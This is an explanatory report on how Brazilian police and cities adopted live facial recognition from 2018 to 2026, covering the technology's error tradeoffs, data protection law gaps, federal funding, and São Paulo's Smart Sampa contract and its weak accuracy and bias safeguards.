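# Police facial recognition in Brazil: what happened when deployment came before rules

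## How police facial recognition works, and the law Brazil had when it arrived

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of wanted people in real time, and alerts an operator when it finds a close resemblance. Brazilian police began using it around 2018 and 2019. The constitution protected privacy and Congress had just passed a general data protection law, but Brazil had no federal statute on facial recognition or on how police may handle personal data, and it still has neither. This section explains the software, how Brazil divides police work among several bodies, and one article of the data protection law.

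### From a face to an alert

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into three parts. A detector finds a face in the image, then straightens and resizes it. A feature extractor, now a neural network trained on photographs of thousands or millions of people, turns that face into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then computes a similarity score for two templates, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network to produce templates that score high for two photographs of the same person and low for photographs of different people, whatever the light, angle or expression. No two photographs of a face are identical, so even photographs of the same person never score a perfect match, and somebody has to choose the cut-off score that counts as a match.

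In live use, the operator first runs a photograph of each wanted person through the network and stores the resulting templates as a watchlist. When someone walks past the camera, the software makes a template of their face and scores it against every entry. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system raises an alert. A false alert is one that matches a passer-by to someone else on the watchlist.

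A score depends only on the two pictures being compared, so a score of 0.92 does not mean there is a 92 percent chance that they show the same person. The chance that an alert is right also depends on the length of the watchlist, the size of the crowd and the number of wanted people in it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two different people score above the threshold once in a million comparisons, and that the watchlist holds 10,000 faces. Each passer-by who is not wanted is compared with all 10,000 faces, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 percent. If 100,000 people pass in a day, the system raises about 1,000 false alerts. If 50 of them are wanted and the system identifies 45, fewer than one alert in twenty concerns the right person.

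If the operator now raises the threshold until a false match happens once in 100 million comparisons, false alerts drop to about ten a day. Some wanted people, filmed in bad light or from above, also score too low, so the system might find only 35 of the 50. Nearly four in five alerts are then correct, but 15 wanted people pass unnoticed, up from 5. Real comparisons are less uniform because some faces resemble many others, but every operator faces the same tradeoff between false alerts and misses. No federal statute in Brazil sets the threshold, and each programme, including São Paulo's, picks its own.

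Picture quality matters about as much as the threshold. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 return the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots. Suppliers and police can easily misuse that figure, because it comes from standardised photographs of people who faced the camera and cooperated, and accuracy "falls off sharply" without those conditions. The figure also covers only searches for people who are in the database. Nearly everyone who passes a street camera is on no watchlist, so the relevant measure for them is how reliably the software rejects a face it should not match.

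Most facial recognition algorithms shrink the face to between 112 by 112 and 256 by 256 pixels, too small to show skin pores or individual hairs. A trained person with a sharp image can see details the software loses, and can sometimes rule out a match that the software rates highly because a scar or mole appears in one picture and not in the other. That is a good reason to have a person check each alert before police make an arrest, although the check is worth little if the street image is blurred.

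### One face, a crowd, or a recording

Police and companies use the same software for different jobs. The US Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes verification, which compares a face with one known face, from identification, which searches a database for a match. Many Brazilians know verification from football. According to Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD (2025), fans register their faces when they buy tickets, and a camera at the turnstile checks whether the person arriving is the buyer. The usual error is to reject a genuine ticket-holder, who can then show an identity card.

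Searching a crowd is harder than checking one person's identity at a turnstile, because the system compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist. Passers-by have not claimed to be anyone and may not know that a camera is scanning them. A false match in the street sends an officer towards somebody who has done nothing, whereas at a turnstile it helps only an impostor.

Police can also search recordings. An investigator takes a still from a shop's security camera, for example, and runs it against a database of photographs. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, NPL (2025), describes two settings for such a search, the number of matches the system returns and the minimum similarity a match must have. Without a minimum, the search would return the full number of faces even if the culprit was not in the database. The investigator then has a list of candidates to check by other means.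 When police search live video for people with arrest warrants, a judge has already ordered the arrest, and police have to establish whether they have found the right person. In a search of recordings, nobody has yet established who committed the crime, so a lookalike can become a suspect. Arguments for or against one kind of search therefore do not fully apply to the other.

### Who polices Brazil, and who keeps the warrants

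Brazil is a federation of 26 states and a Federal District, and most policing belongs to the states. Under Article 144 of the Constitution, the military police patrol in uniform and keep public order. They have military ranks and discipline but answer to the state governor. The civil police investigate crimes and run the police stations, each under a *delegado*, a police chief with a law degree. A patrol officer who detains someone after a facial recognition alert normally hands that person to the civil police. The Federal Police handle federal crimes and the borders.

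The powers of municipal guards matter because city governments, as well as states, run facial recognition programmes. The Constitution lets cities create these guards to protect municipal property, services and facilities, but whether they could also patrol like police was long disputed. In February 2025 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that they may do urban security work, including patrols, but not criminal investigation.

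Under Article 5 of the Constitution, police may arrest a person only if they are caught in the act of a crime or named in a written, reasoned order from a judge, with a narrow exception for military offences. A facial recognition alert meets neither condition, so the arrest depends on the warrant a judge has already issued for the person on the watchlist. The system can therefore be no more reliable than the warrant records.

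Those records are in the BNMP, the national database of arrest warrants. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, runs the database, and the courts fill it in. Under a 2011 change to the Code of Criminal Procedure, judges must register their warrants there, and any police officer may carry out a registered warrant, even outside the issuing judge's territory. Police do not have to ask thousands of courts one by one, but they depend on the courts to keep the entries up to date. If a judge revokes a warrant and the court fails to update the entry, the software can identify a man correctly and officers can still detain him when no court wants him arrested. Better facial recognition will not fix these outdated entries, known as stale warrants.

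### The law that Congress left for later

Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD), Law 13,709 of August 2018, classes biometric data linked to a person as sensitive and sets strict conditions for using it. Article 4 largely exempts police from those conditions. In IAPP's *Brazilian General Data Protection Law (LGPD, English translation)*, the article excludes processing "done exclusively for purposes of" public safety, national defence, state security, or investigating and prosecuting crimes. Paragraph 1 of the article adds that such processing "shall be governed by specific legislation", with measures that are proportional and strictly necessary.

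Legislators made this omission deliberately, according to the Comissão de Juristas' *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública* (2020), a draft of the missing law by a panel that the president of the Chamber of Deputies appointed in November 2019. Congress did not pass the draft, and despite bills and ministry rules since 2019, Brazil does not have the promised statute. When the European Union was assessing whether Brazil protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely, the board of EU privacy regulators (EDPB, 2025) knew of no Brazilian law on police data processing, and the European Commission confirmed this.

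The word "exclusively" narrows the Article 4 exclusion. The ANPD holds that football clubs' face checks fall wholly under the LGPD because they arise from a consumer relationship, and that the partial regime of Article 4 can apply only when a club passes the data to the police. By the same reasoning, a city that used one camera network both to manage traffic and to look for wanted people would have a weaker claim to the exclusion than a police force that used its cameras only to look for wanted people.

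Even for purely police work, Article 4 leaves some duties in place. The consolidated text in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018) contains four that matter here:

- Under paragraph 1, the future law must respect due process, the LGPD's general principles and the rights of the people whose data police process. The principles include data quality, meaning accurate and up-to-date records, and non-discrimination.
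- Under paragraph 2, a private company may not process data for these purposes, except in procedures under the authority of a public body, which must be reported specifically to the ANPD.
- Under paragraph 3, the ANPD issues technical opinions or recommendations and must request data protection impact reports from those responsible. The Portuguese is *deverá solicitar*, a duty to ask and not merely a power.
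- Under paragraph 4, no private company may process the whole of such a database unless the state owns all of its capital.

Paragraph 3 sets no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. Paragraph 1 is also weak, because its safeguards are worded as instructions to the legislators who would write the specific law. It is unclear whether they bind the police if that law is never written.

In a September 2022 ruling on data sharing between public bodies (ADI 6649), the Federal Supreme Court required a legitimate, specific and explicit purpose, a use compatible with that purpose, and no more data than the purpose needs. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), the European Commission interprets the ruling as extending the LGPD's main principles, rights and objectives to all processing by public authorities, including the police, and so calls the LGPD's public security exemption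 "partial". The ANPD took the same position in a 2024 note to the Ministry of Justice, quoted by the EDPB, which said that the absence of a specific law "does not grant broad and unrestricted authorization to security agencies".

How far the ANPD can enforce this is less clear. The Commission credits it with investigative and corrective powers over police. The EDPB says the ANPD's role towards police seems "mainly an advisory" one for some processing, and that the LGPD's partial application may create legal uncertainty. The ANPD's own account is closer to the EDPB's. It says it can give opinions and recommendations, limited to the public interest, due process, the general principles and people's rights. The ANPD's narrower reading of its own powers probably deserves more weight than the Commission's. Even where the LGPD applies in full, the ANPD cannot fine a public body.

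The Commission's broader conclusion, that Brazilian law limits police access to what is strictly necessary, concerned personal data transferred from Europe. The safeguards the Commission examined in most detail were court orders for phone calls, internet records, and bank and tax data. None of those rules sets conditions for comparing the faces of everyone on a street with a watchlist.

Other protections do not depend on the LGPD. The Constitution protects private life, and a person can file a *habeas data* action to see or correct records that a public body holds about them. Courts can order the state to stop an unlawful practice or to pay compensation, and the Constitution gives public prosecutors a role in supervising the police.

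### What "unregulated" means here

The legal gap was wider at the start than it later became. A police force that began using facial recognition in 2019 was bound by older constitutional rights, but by little else that applied directly to the data. Most of the LGPD, including Article 4, took effect only in 2020, and its penalties in August 2021. The government named the ANPD's first directors in November 2020. The Supreme Court recognised data protection as a fundamental right in 2020, and Congress added it to the Constitution in February 2022. The Court decided ADI 6649 later that year.

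Brazil has no federal statute that settles which bodies may scan a crowd, for which offences, who may go on a watchlist, how accurate the system must be, how long police may keep the faces of people who matched nobody, or who checks any of this. Critics often go further and say the field has no rules at all. Slides presenting the *Levantamento Nacional sobre o Uso do Reconhecimento Facial na Segurança Pública* (2025), a national survey by CESeC, a research centre on public security, and the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU), list the absence of both a regulatory framework and ANPD supervision. The first claim is fair if it means a specific statute. The second goes too far, since the ANPD has reviewed a federal stadium security project and issued 23 recommendations on it, though recommendations are a weak form of supervision.

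The main legal dispute is whether police need such a statute before they scan anyone. One side argues that police can go ahead because they already have a duty to carry out warrants, a judge signed each one, and an officer with a good memory could do the same job on a street corner. The other side relies on the constitutional principle that only a law may restrict a fundamental right. The second argument seems stronger, because a warrant authorises the arrest of the person it names, not the biometric measurement of the thousands of other people who walk by. States and cities cannot easily provide this legal basis themselves, since the 2022 amendment reserved legislation on personal data to the federal level.

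## How the systems spread from 2018 to 2026

States and cities adopted facial recognition without a federal statute to regulate it. In 2018 Bahia became the first state to make live facial recognition a regular part of policing. By September 2025 researchers counted 442 facial recognition projects across Brazil. The early police projects mostly scanned crowds at festivals and football matches. Later projects put permanent cameras on ordinary streets, in São Paulo and in towns of a few thousand people.

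### Festivals, stadiums and the first arrests

Researchers at CESeC and the DPU trace the spread of these systems to the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics, according to Rodrigues (2025), a report on their national mapping for the public news agency Agência Brasil. For the World Cup, the federal government equipped the host cities with command centres where several agencies could watch the same cameras. Neither event left police with routine live facial recognition, but forces that already had control rooms, camera networks and staff to watch them could add face-matching software more easily than forces without them.

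Transport companies used facial recognition before most police did. According to Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*, the first projects, from the early 2010s, were mainly schemes in which intercity operators required a face check for service. The 37 cities in the title come from a 2019 survey by researcher Louise Marie Hurel's institute. The survey included transport schemes, so police must have been scanning crowds in fewer than 37 cities.

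Bahia's security department placed its cameras where many people pass. The main aim was to find people with arrest warrants, though the state also included missing people and vehicle number plates from the start. In 2019 police made their first Carnival arrests with the system. Brasil de Fato reported that the same year, the cameras captured the faces of more than 1.3 million people at the Micareta, an out-of-season carnival in Feira de Santana. The system raised 903 alerts, and police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. Festivals probably appealed to police because a few cameras could scan a huge crowd quickly.

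Rio de Janeiro tried the technology at the 2019 Carnival too. *TICs, Dados e Segurança Pública*, published by NIC.br, Brazil's domain-name registry, mentions cameras used to look for wanted people on the city's streets. The trial took place in Copacabana, and police also installed the software at the Maracanã football stadium and Santos Dumont airport. A 2022 police document described by Brasil de Fato lists only the stadium and the airport as 2019 sites, perhaps because the Carnival cameras were temporary.

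Other places followed within months. NIC.br's *Uso do Reconhecimento Facial em Políticas Públicas* lists two early adopters: the June festival in Campina Grande, in the state of Paraíba, which used the technology for security, and public transport in Recife. Between March and October 2019, police in four states arrested 151 people after facial recognition alerts, according to figures from the research network Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, published by Brasil de Fato.

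### Federal money from 2019

The Ministry of Justice began promoting the technology while these trials were under way. In August 2019, General Guilherme Theophilo, then the national secretary of public security, told a committee of the Chamber of Deputies what the federal government would help states to buy. His presentation, *Emendas Parlamentares para a Segurança Pública*, listed items under a programme against violent crime, including video monitoring with facial recognition, plate reading and artificial intelligence, as well as radios, forensic supplies and training.

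Ordinance 793, which the justice minister Sérgio Moro signed on 24 October 2019, made support for facial recognition part of the funding line for fighting violent crime (Pereira, *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira*, 2025). The money came from the National Public Security Fund, which transfers federal money to funds run by the states and the Federal District. The ministry had set the method for dividing it three months earlier (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública, *Portaria nº 631, de 6 de julho de 2019*, 2019). States therefore received shares under a general formula instead of competing for money with individual camera projects.

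The money did come with conditions, which the fund's 2018 law imposed. Theophilo listed four:

- The state had to have a working public security council.
- It had to have its own public security fund, with a dedicated bank account.
- It had to have a plan for spending the money, in line with national policy.
- It had to connect to the national security databases and keep supplying them with data.

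These conditions were the same whether a state wanted cameras or laboratory supplies, and none concerned facial recognition itself. A state could qualify without testing the software's accuracy, setting a match threshold, limiting the watchlist or assessing the effect on the people scanned.

The ministry was willing to enforce the conditions it cared about. States had until 29 November 2019 to create or adapt their councils and funds. A state that missed the deadline would lose that year's transfer, and the ministry would share the money among the states that had complied. At the end of July, only three states had both in order. The ministry could have used the same pressure to demand basic safeguards for facial recognition while the data protection law was not yet in force.

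It is harder to say how much of the spread the ordinance caused. CESeC/DPU credit it with consolidating the use of the technology, while Pereira dates the start of institutional expansion to it. "Consolidating" seems the better description, since Bahia and Rio were already using the software. The ordinance also covered only one source of money. In the same 2019 presentation, Theophilo asked members of Congress to direct their budget amendments to public security. These amendments are sums that legislators can assign to projects of their choice, and they could pay for projects in municipalities as well as states.

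### Small towns, then Rio and São Paulo

Goiás, in the centre-west, shows how amendments could spread the systems. A 2023 survey reported in Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* found projects in every state. Goiás had the most, with 45, followed by Amazonas with 21, Paraná with 14 and São Paulo with 12. CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, said the distribution followed neither crime statistics nor population.

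Bonópolis, a town in Goiás with about 4,500 inhabitants, 455 kilometres from the state capital, received facial recognition cameras through amendments by a federal deputy known as Delegado Waldir. Pereira, citing 2023 press reports, notes that basic sanitation reached only 38.9 percent of the town's homes. Waldir accepted that small places did not have high rates of the most dangerous crimes, but argued that the goal should be to eliminate crime completely. On that view, residents of small towns have the same claim to protection as those of big cities, but that is not a reason to put cameras before other kinds of protection or basic sanitation.

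Nunes makes the same criticism more widely in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies. In the Goiás towns that received the technology, between 20 and 50 percent of public school pupils had no internet access. In some of the Bahian towns, sanitation services covered fewer than 5 percent of homes. These figures are evidence about priorities but don't show whether the cameras worked.

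Rio's police wanted permanent cameras in poor neighbourhoods. In January 2022 the state's military police proposed an emergency contract for 22 facial recognition cameras in a single community, Biometric Update reported in *Public face biometrics increase in Brazil, scrutinized for biases, rights impact*. The proposal was part of Integrated City, a state programme of social services and public works. The community was apparently Jacarezinho, a favela where a police raid had ended in a massacre the year before. A 2022 police document described by Brasil de Fato cites violence in Jacarezinho as the reason for the cameras and treats the favela as the starting point for expansion across the capital and neighbouring cities. CESeC's researchers objected that the plan set no length for the trials and that the state had not consulted residents. Rio relaunched facial recognition from late 2023, and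 police were acting on its alerts by March 2024.

São Paulo's city government signed the contract for Smart Sampa in August 2023. Rápido no Ar describes a plan to install 20,000 facial recognition cameras by the end of 2024. City Hall's published results for facial recognition begin on 21 November 2024, so the municipal guard was already stopping people based on alerts three months before the Supreme Court settled that guards may patrol.

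### Counting projects and people

The national figures come largely from O Panóptico, a CESeC project that has monitored facial recognition since 2019. According to its *Metodologia de Monitoramento*, it adds a project to its database when a public body starts testing facial recognition, buys it or receives it as a gift, so the figures can include systems that are still being tested. It includes private bodies only if they share data for public security, which excludes ordinary shops and banks. The researchers search news sites, official gazettes, transparency portals and social media, and file freedom of information requests.

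They call a project active if it is out to tender, in testing, in regular use, or in occasional use at events such as Carnival. Projects under study, finished or in litigation count as inactive, although police may well keep using a system while a court considers a case against it.

The population figure has a narrower basis than the number of active projects because it covers only projects in testing or in use. It adds up the 2022 census population of the municipalities where those projects operate, counting each municipality once. A town that has published a tender but not begun testing therefore adds to the number of active projects but not to the population figure. Once the town switches on a single camera, all its residents count as potentially under surveillance.

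| Date of count | Projects | People potentially covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | at least 165 | 47.6 million | Agência Brasil |
| November 2024 | 306 active | not given | Pereira |
| 2025, month not given | 337 active | 81 million | CESeC/DPU |
| April 2025 | at least 376 active | almost 83 million | Rodrigues |
| September 2025 | 442 | 87 million | Nunes |

The 2023 row comes from Agência Brasil's *Over 47 mi may be under facial recognition surveillance in Brazil* (2023). The figures 337 and 376 both belong to the 2025 mapping. The 337 comes from presentation slides and probably reflects an earlier update of the database, which CESeC revises every month. The last row may not be fully comparable, because Nunes reports the number of projects using facial recognition and does not say whether all were active.

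The mapping also included a survey of governments between July and December 2024. Rodrigues reports that 23 of the 27 states, counting the Federal District, supplied information; Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe did not answer. Amazonas had the second-highest number of projects in 2023, so its missing reply left a large gap in the official replies.

Between December 2023 and September 2025, the number of projects rose about 2.7 times, while the population covered rose about 1.8 times. This may be because new projects are reaching smaller places, or because cities already counted are adding more projects, which doesn't increase the population covered. Part of the rise may come from better monitoring, since CESeC's website now accepts tips from the public, but that is unlikely to account for most of it.

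The number of projects is also a poor measure of the number of cameras, because a project in a town like Bonópolis counts the same as Smart Sampa. In November 2024, the Centre-West had 84 active projects, nearly as many as the far more populous Southeast with 93, according to Pereira.

### São Paulo's 50,000 cameras

São Paulo's Smart Sampa programme had 21,310 cameras in November 2024 and 40,000 in September 2025, according to the city government's second transparency report on it, *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*. The programme had installed half of the 40,000. The other half belonged to companies, shops, apartment blocks and private homes that had connected them to the city's control centre under a public call for partners.

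By June 2026 Smart Sampa had about 50,000 cameras. Estadão's *Smart Sampa Cidadão* (2026), a page the newspaper produced with information from City Hall, lists 20,000 cameras belonging to the city and 30,000 belonging to public and private partners. All the net growth since September 2025 had therefore come from partners. City Hall gave the same total in October, in Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* (2026).

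Relying on partners affects where the cameras are. In September 2025 the West Zone had 11,037 cameras, more than any other part of the city. The much more populous East Zone had 8,159, and the North Zone had 3,120. One likely reason is that coverage depends partly on where businesses and apartment blocks already own cameras and agree to share them, as well as on police priorities.

The 50,000 cameras may not all recognise faces, and City Hall does not break down the total by function. The original contract called for 20,000 cameras programmed for facial recognition, the same number the city now has of its own. The totals don't show how many partner cameras also feed the face-matching software, and some may supply only ordinary video or number plates. The number used for facial recognition can also grow without new equipment. Where a system compares faces on central computers, an operator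 can add an existing camera to the search if its pictures are sharp enough.

The watchlist grew even faster than the camera network. The state security department supplied Smart Sampa with images of about 80,000 wanted people in the first reporting period and 172,000 in the second, which ended in November 2025. São Paulo's city government acknowledges that a longer list makes alerts based on mere resemblance more likely. If every camera scanned faces and each new camera saw as many people as the old ones, 1.9 times the cameras and 2.15 times the faces on the list would produce about four times as many comparisons. The true increase is probably smaller, because some cameras do not scan faces, and the city also raised its threshold slightly. Still, the number of cameras alone understates the growth in the system's capacity to search.

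By November 2025 the city had also fitted 100 of the cameras to motorcycles of the municipal guard and the state's military police, and had connected 35 city buses. The transparency report describes the motorcycle cameras as detecting "irregularities" during patrols but does not specify whether they compare faces.

The helicopter that City Hall launched on 23 June 2026 has facial recognition, plate readers and heat sensors, and sends live images to the Smart Sampa centre. Estadão describes it as a proof of concept, with at least four hours of flight a day. Its uses include police operations, large events, environmental monitoring and civil defence.

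The range advertised for facial recognition from the São Paulo city government's helicopter is optically implausible. Headlines, including the one on *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial* (Farias, 2026), give it as 40 kilometres. A face is about 16 centimetres wide, so an image of it 112 pixels across, a common input size for the software, must show details about 1.4 millimetres wide. Because diffraction blurs the image in any lens, capturing that detail from 40 kilometres would require a lens opening nearly 19 metres wide. Even a very crude image of a face, 20 pixels across, would require an opening of more than three metres. The 40 kilometres more likely describes how far the aircraft can spot large objects or transmit its pictures.

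### From wanted people to other uses

"Wanted people" was already a broad category that went beyond violent fugitives. It includes people who owe child support, since Brazilian judges can order civil imprisonment for that debt. Police arrested 1,198 people through Smart Sampa's facial recognition between May and November 2025. São Paulo's city government classed 595 of them as "other", which covers child support debtors and offences ranging from traffic crimes to illegal possession of weapons.

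Missing people are a different case because most have done nothing unlawful and the city has no judge's warrant to rely on. Smart Sampa located 39 in its first reporting period and 63 in its second. Of the 63, the authorities returned 23 to their families and sent the other 40 to a police station, where officers could close the missing-person report. City Hall says police close the case when someone is in good condition and does not want to go home. Finding a lost child or a confused elderly person is probably the least controversial use of the technology, but an adult who left home deliberately may object to it.

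Plate reading searches for a vehicle instead of a face, so it raises fewer problems of mistaken identity, but it still records where people's cars and motorcycles go. Between May and November 2025 it helped the authorities seize 703 vehicles, 588 of them motorcycles, and arrest 196 people. In June 2026 City Hall extended plate reading to the public through an app, Smart Sampa Cidadão. A user points a phone at a number plate, and the app checks it against official databases. If the vehicle is stolen or irregular, the case goes to the monitoring centre, where staff validate it before sending a team. The user gets no details and stays anonymous to the officers.

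The civil police also use Smart Sampa for investigations. In the same six months of 2025, the programme answered 407 official requests from them, including 33 about high-profile cases. São Paulo's city government says this work has helped identify suspects through facial recognition and plate reading. These suspects may not have warrants against them, so not all of the safeguards that the city built around warrants apply.

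Stadiums have gone furthest in requiring face checks for entry. A 2023 sports law required large venues to identify spectators biometrically. Police have also scanned stadium crowds for people with warrants. In Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, military police removed a spectator from the stands during the state championship final in April 2024 because the system had misidentified him as a fugitive. The state government then suspended the force's use of facial recognition, which had reportedly led to the detention of more than ten people.

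## Contracts, money and suppliers

Brazilian governments have obtained facial recognition through donations, federal grants, legislators' budget amendments, large telecom contracts and public tenders. São Paulo's city government began with a donated camera platform, then rented a complete surveillance service from a private consortium for roughly R$10 million a month. The city's terms specified how many cameras it wanted and how quickly the supplier must report a data leak, but were much vaguer about how often the face-matching software could be wrong. In October and November 2026, the press reported two data exposures, which raised questions about how well the city and its suppliers protect what the cameras collect.

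### Gifts, grants and a telecom contract

Before Smart Sampa, São Paulo had a programme called City Câmeras, which gathered video from public and private cameras on one website for municipal guards to watch. The platform was provided through a donation that ended on 27 June 2021. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Termo de Referência Plataforma Smart Sampa*, an early version of the terms for the new system, cites this as a reason for urgency. The guards had come to rely on a central platform, and the city now had to pay for one.

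The city's plan for 2021 to 2024 had also set a target of integrating 20,000 surveillance cameras by 2024, with at least 200 camera points in each administrative district. Because the target was a number of cameras, the city could meet it whether or not the cameras reduced crime.

Federal money, under Ordinance 793 or through a budget amendment, helps a government buy a system, but somebody still has to pay for connections, repairs and software in later years.

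The Intercept Brasil reported in 2021 that Bahia had hired the telephone operator Oi and the technology company Avantia, for R$665 million, to extend its facial recognition system to 78 municipalities. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei had supplied technology for the first phase. Reported spending since 2019 is about R$600 million, which is consistent with the contract because its value is a ceiling and the state pays as the companies deliver. A telecom operator is a natural main contractor because cameras in dozens of towns need a network to send their pictures to a control room. The drawback is that the police then buy the face-matching software as one part of a much larger deal.

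### What São Paulo set out to buy

São Paulo's terms of reference described a platform much broader than facial recognition. It would start with public security and gradually expand to health, education, traffic, transport, housing and street cleaning, until it served every municipal body. The city would rent all of this as a service, from the software "to the chairs" in the control rooms. The supplier would install and maintain the cameras, provide the connections, and build and furnish the operations centres.

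The order was for 20,000 cameras within 18 months of signature:

- 14,000 fixed cameras with video analysis
- 3,000 cameras for reading number plates
- 2,000 panoramic cameras
- 500 cameras that can pan, tilt and zoom
- 500 cameras with thermal vision

The platform also had to accept pictures from 10,000 cameras owned by utility companies and 10,000 owned by residents. Facial recognition was one of five functions that had to work from the first day, along with motion detection, virtual fences, plate reading and traffic flow measurement. The supplier could add other kinds of video analysis over the 18 months.

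Bundling has advantages. One company is responsible when a camera fails, the city does not have to make a dozen suppliers' products work together, and it does not end up owning obsolete equipment. But a city dissatisfied with one part, such as the face matching, could not easily replace it, because the same supplier would also be running the cameras, the storage and the control room.

The terms would have deepened this dependence over time. They called for spare computing capacity equal to 20 percent of the platform's total, so that the city could run other systems on it, and for tools that would let officials build applications there without writing code. Each department that moved its work onto the platform would make leaving more expensive. The document also included safeguards, such as links to other systems and detailed documentation so that the policy could continue. It listed the chance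 for other cities to copy the model as a benefit.

### The auction and the winners

The city published its call for bids in August 2022 and suspended it on 2 December, according to *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* (Palhares and Villela, 2023). A second attempt in May 2023 went ahead after an appeal judge lifted an injunction. J1 Diário reported that the auction would take place three days later than planned. The city signed the contract that August.

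At a city council hearing in November 2022, councillor Celso Giannazi said that the mayor's administration should bring the project to the council for debate (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2022). Daniel Annenberg, the councillor who had requested the hearing, did not oppose the cameras outright but suggested signs near them, an e-mail address where people could ask for their data to be deleted, and the periodic deletion of images. But a city can buy surveillance equipment in the same way as other services, and the administration did not need the council to approve rules for facial recognition before it held the auction.

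São Paulo used an electronic auction (*pregão*), in which suppliers bid against each other online. Brazilian law reserves this method for common goods and services, meaning those that a buyer can describe by ordinary market standards. The method was an awkward fit, because the city conceded in its early terms of reference that it could not buy an off-the-shelf product for the purpose. It argued in the same passage that many of the parts did exist ready-made. That is true of cameras and furniture, but less obviously true of software that picks wanted people out of a crowd, because the software's error rate depends on the cameras, watchlist and threshold used in that city.

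A consortium called Smart City won the contract. Jornal 24 Horas' *Smart Sampa* (2026) names its original members as CLD, Flama Serviços, PK9 and Camerite. CLD, formerly Consladel, started in construction and moved into traffic radars. Flama supplies guards, camera monitoring and cleaning, and PK9 manages outsourced staff. These specialisms suit a contract that covered installation and staffing as well as software, but they also mean that the city probably depended on Camerite alone for the face matching.

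Costa (2026), in *Falhas no Smart Sampa expõem Sentinelx e contrato de R$ 588 milhões*, reports that the contract is worth R$588 million, or just under five years of service at roughly R$10 million a month. For the 20,000 cameras in the original order, the monthly price is about R$500 per camera, including the platform, control rooms and support. The figures include no separate price for facial recognition, so they can't be used to calculate the cost of each arrest made through it.

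The early terms based payment on the price of the platform, control room equipment rental, support staff, the number of cameras installed and the cost of moving them, so the supplier earned more as the network grew. Payment did not depend on how many alerts were correct.

### Accuracy, bias, errors and audits

Bidders had to show that they had done similar work and present a platform with at least 1,000 cameras installed. The chosen company had to give a demonstration within ten days. Technicians from the city's security department would give each requirement two points if the platform fully met it, one if it partly did and zero if it did not.

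A test like this can show that the system finds a face and returns a match, but it is a poor way to measure how often those matches are wrong. Two systems with false match rates as far apart as those in the first section's example could both earn two points. To tell them apart, the city would have needed a large set of test faces, a fixed threshold and a maximum error rate.

The clauses on bidders' qualifications, documentation and service levels also did not call for tests of whether errors fall more often on Black people, women or any other group. The city almost certainly knew about the issue, since racial bias dominated the part of the 2022 hearing in which councillors set out their concerns. Eduardo Suplicy, who chaired the hearing, compared the plan with cases in which police had wrongly identified Black people from photographs.

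The terms were much stricter about computer security than about mistaken identity. The supplier had to tell the city immediately about suspected attacks, improper access, data leaks and security failures, and say how long each would take to fix. The clause also covered "any other incident", but everything it listed concerned the platform's security or continued operation. The clause did not require the supplier to count or report false alerts, so the city would have to collect those figures itself from the guards who answer the alerts.

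São Paulo's city government required the supplier to hand over the reports of all tests and audits. This gives the city a right to see any reports that exist, but it does not oblige anyone to commission an audit, nor does it require auditors to be independent. Jornal 24 Horas, republishing an article from the technology site TecMundo, reports that the city monitors compliance with the technical requirements but does not carry out independent audits of the AI models.

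Regular audits would matter more here than for a product that stays the same, because the terms called for software under constant development, with updates installed while the system was running. A demonstration before the contract was signed could not show how later versions would perform. An update to the network that turns faces into templates can shift similarity scores, and a threshold that worked well before may then produce more false alerts or miss more wanted people.

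In December 2025 SentinelX, a company founded a month after the contract was signed, replaced Camerite in the consortium. SentinelX says on its website that it develops the AI, recognition, officer dispatch and integration itself, with no licensed software. Unless it took over Camerite's software, the 2023 demonstration cannot have tested the system that now scans São Paulo's streets. A contract for such a service could require a new accuracy test whenever the company behind the algorithm changes, and the test would cost little compared with R$588 million.

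### Data, source code and the way out

São Paulo's contract gave the city fairly strong control over its recordings. The supplier needed the city's formal authorisation to pass data to third parties or use it for other purposes, and had to comply with the LGPD. The compliance requirement is useful because the LGPD largely exempts police work and its application to the police is disputed, but a contract can still bind the company to its rules.

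The terms required the platform to keep all footage for at least 15 days but set no maximum. The city could choose a longer period and change it at any time. Clips that officers saved as evidence would stay on the platform until the contract ended, as would user and operational data. The clips then had to move to another platform.

The city could therefore take its evidence with it if it left the contract, but it would not own the software. The terms specified software as a service, so the city pays to use a program that the supplier runs and keeps. Jornal 24 Horas reports that SentinelX controls the source code, the AI models and their training data, and that the city has no access to them. The city also lacks detailed information about the training criteria. If it changed supplier, the new company would have to bring its own face-matching software, choose a new threshold and build new templates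 from the watchlist photographs.

Suppliers have a reasonable case for keeping their code secret, since it is their main asset and most software buyers never see it. The code alone would also reveal little about accuracy, because a neural network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned in training. The city most needs the right to test the system on faces it has chosen and to publish the results. This would let outsiders check the supplier's claims while protecting its secrets.

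Prodam, the city's technology company, has described the dependence as a risk. Its *Plano de Negócio Preliminar da Oportunidade* proposes a partnership to develop a similar platform that São Paulo's public sector would govern. It says that the original contract, for a service managed by third parties, was the way to install cameras quickly. It says the new partnership would bring know-how in-house, guarantee the city's sovereignty over its data and reduce the risk of "vendor lock-in", or dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave.

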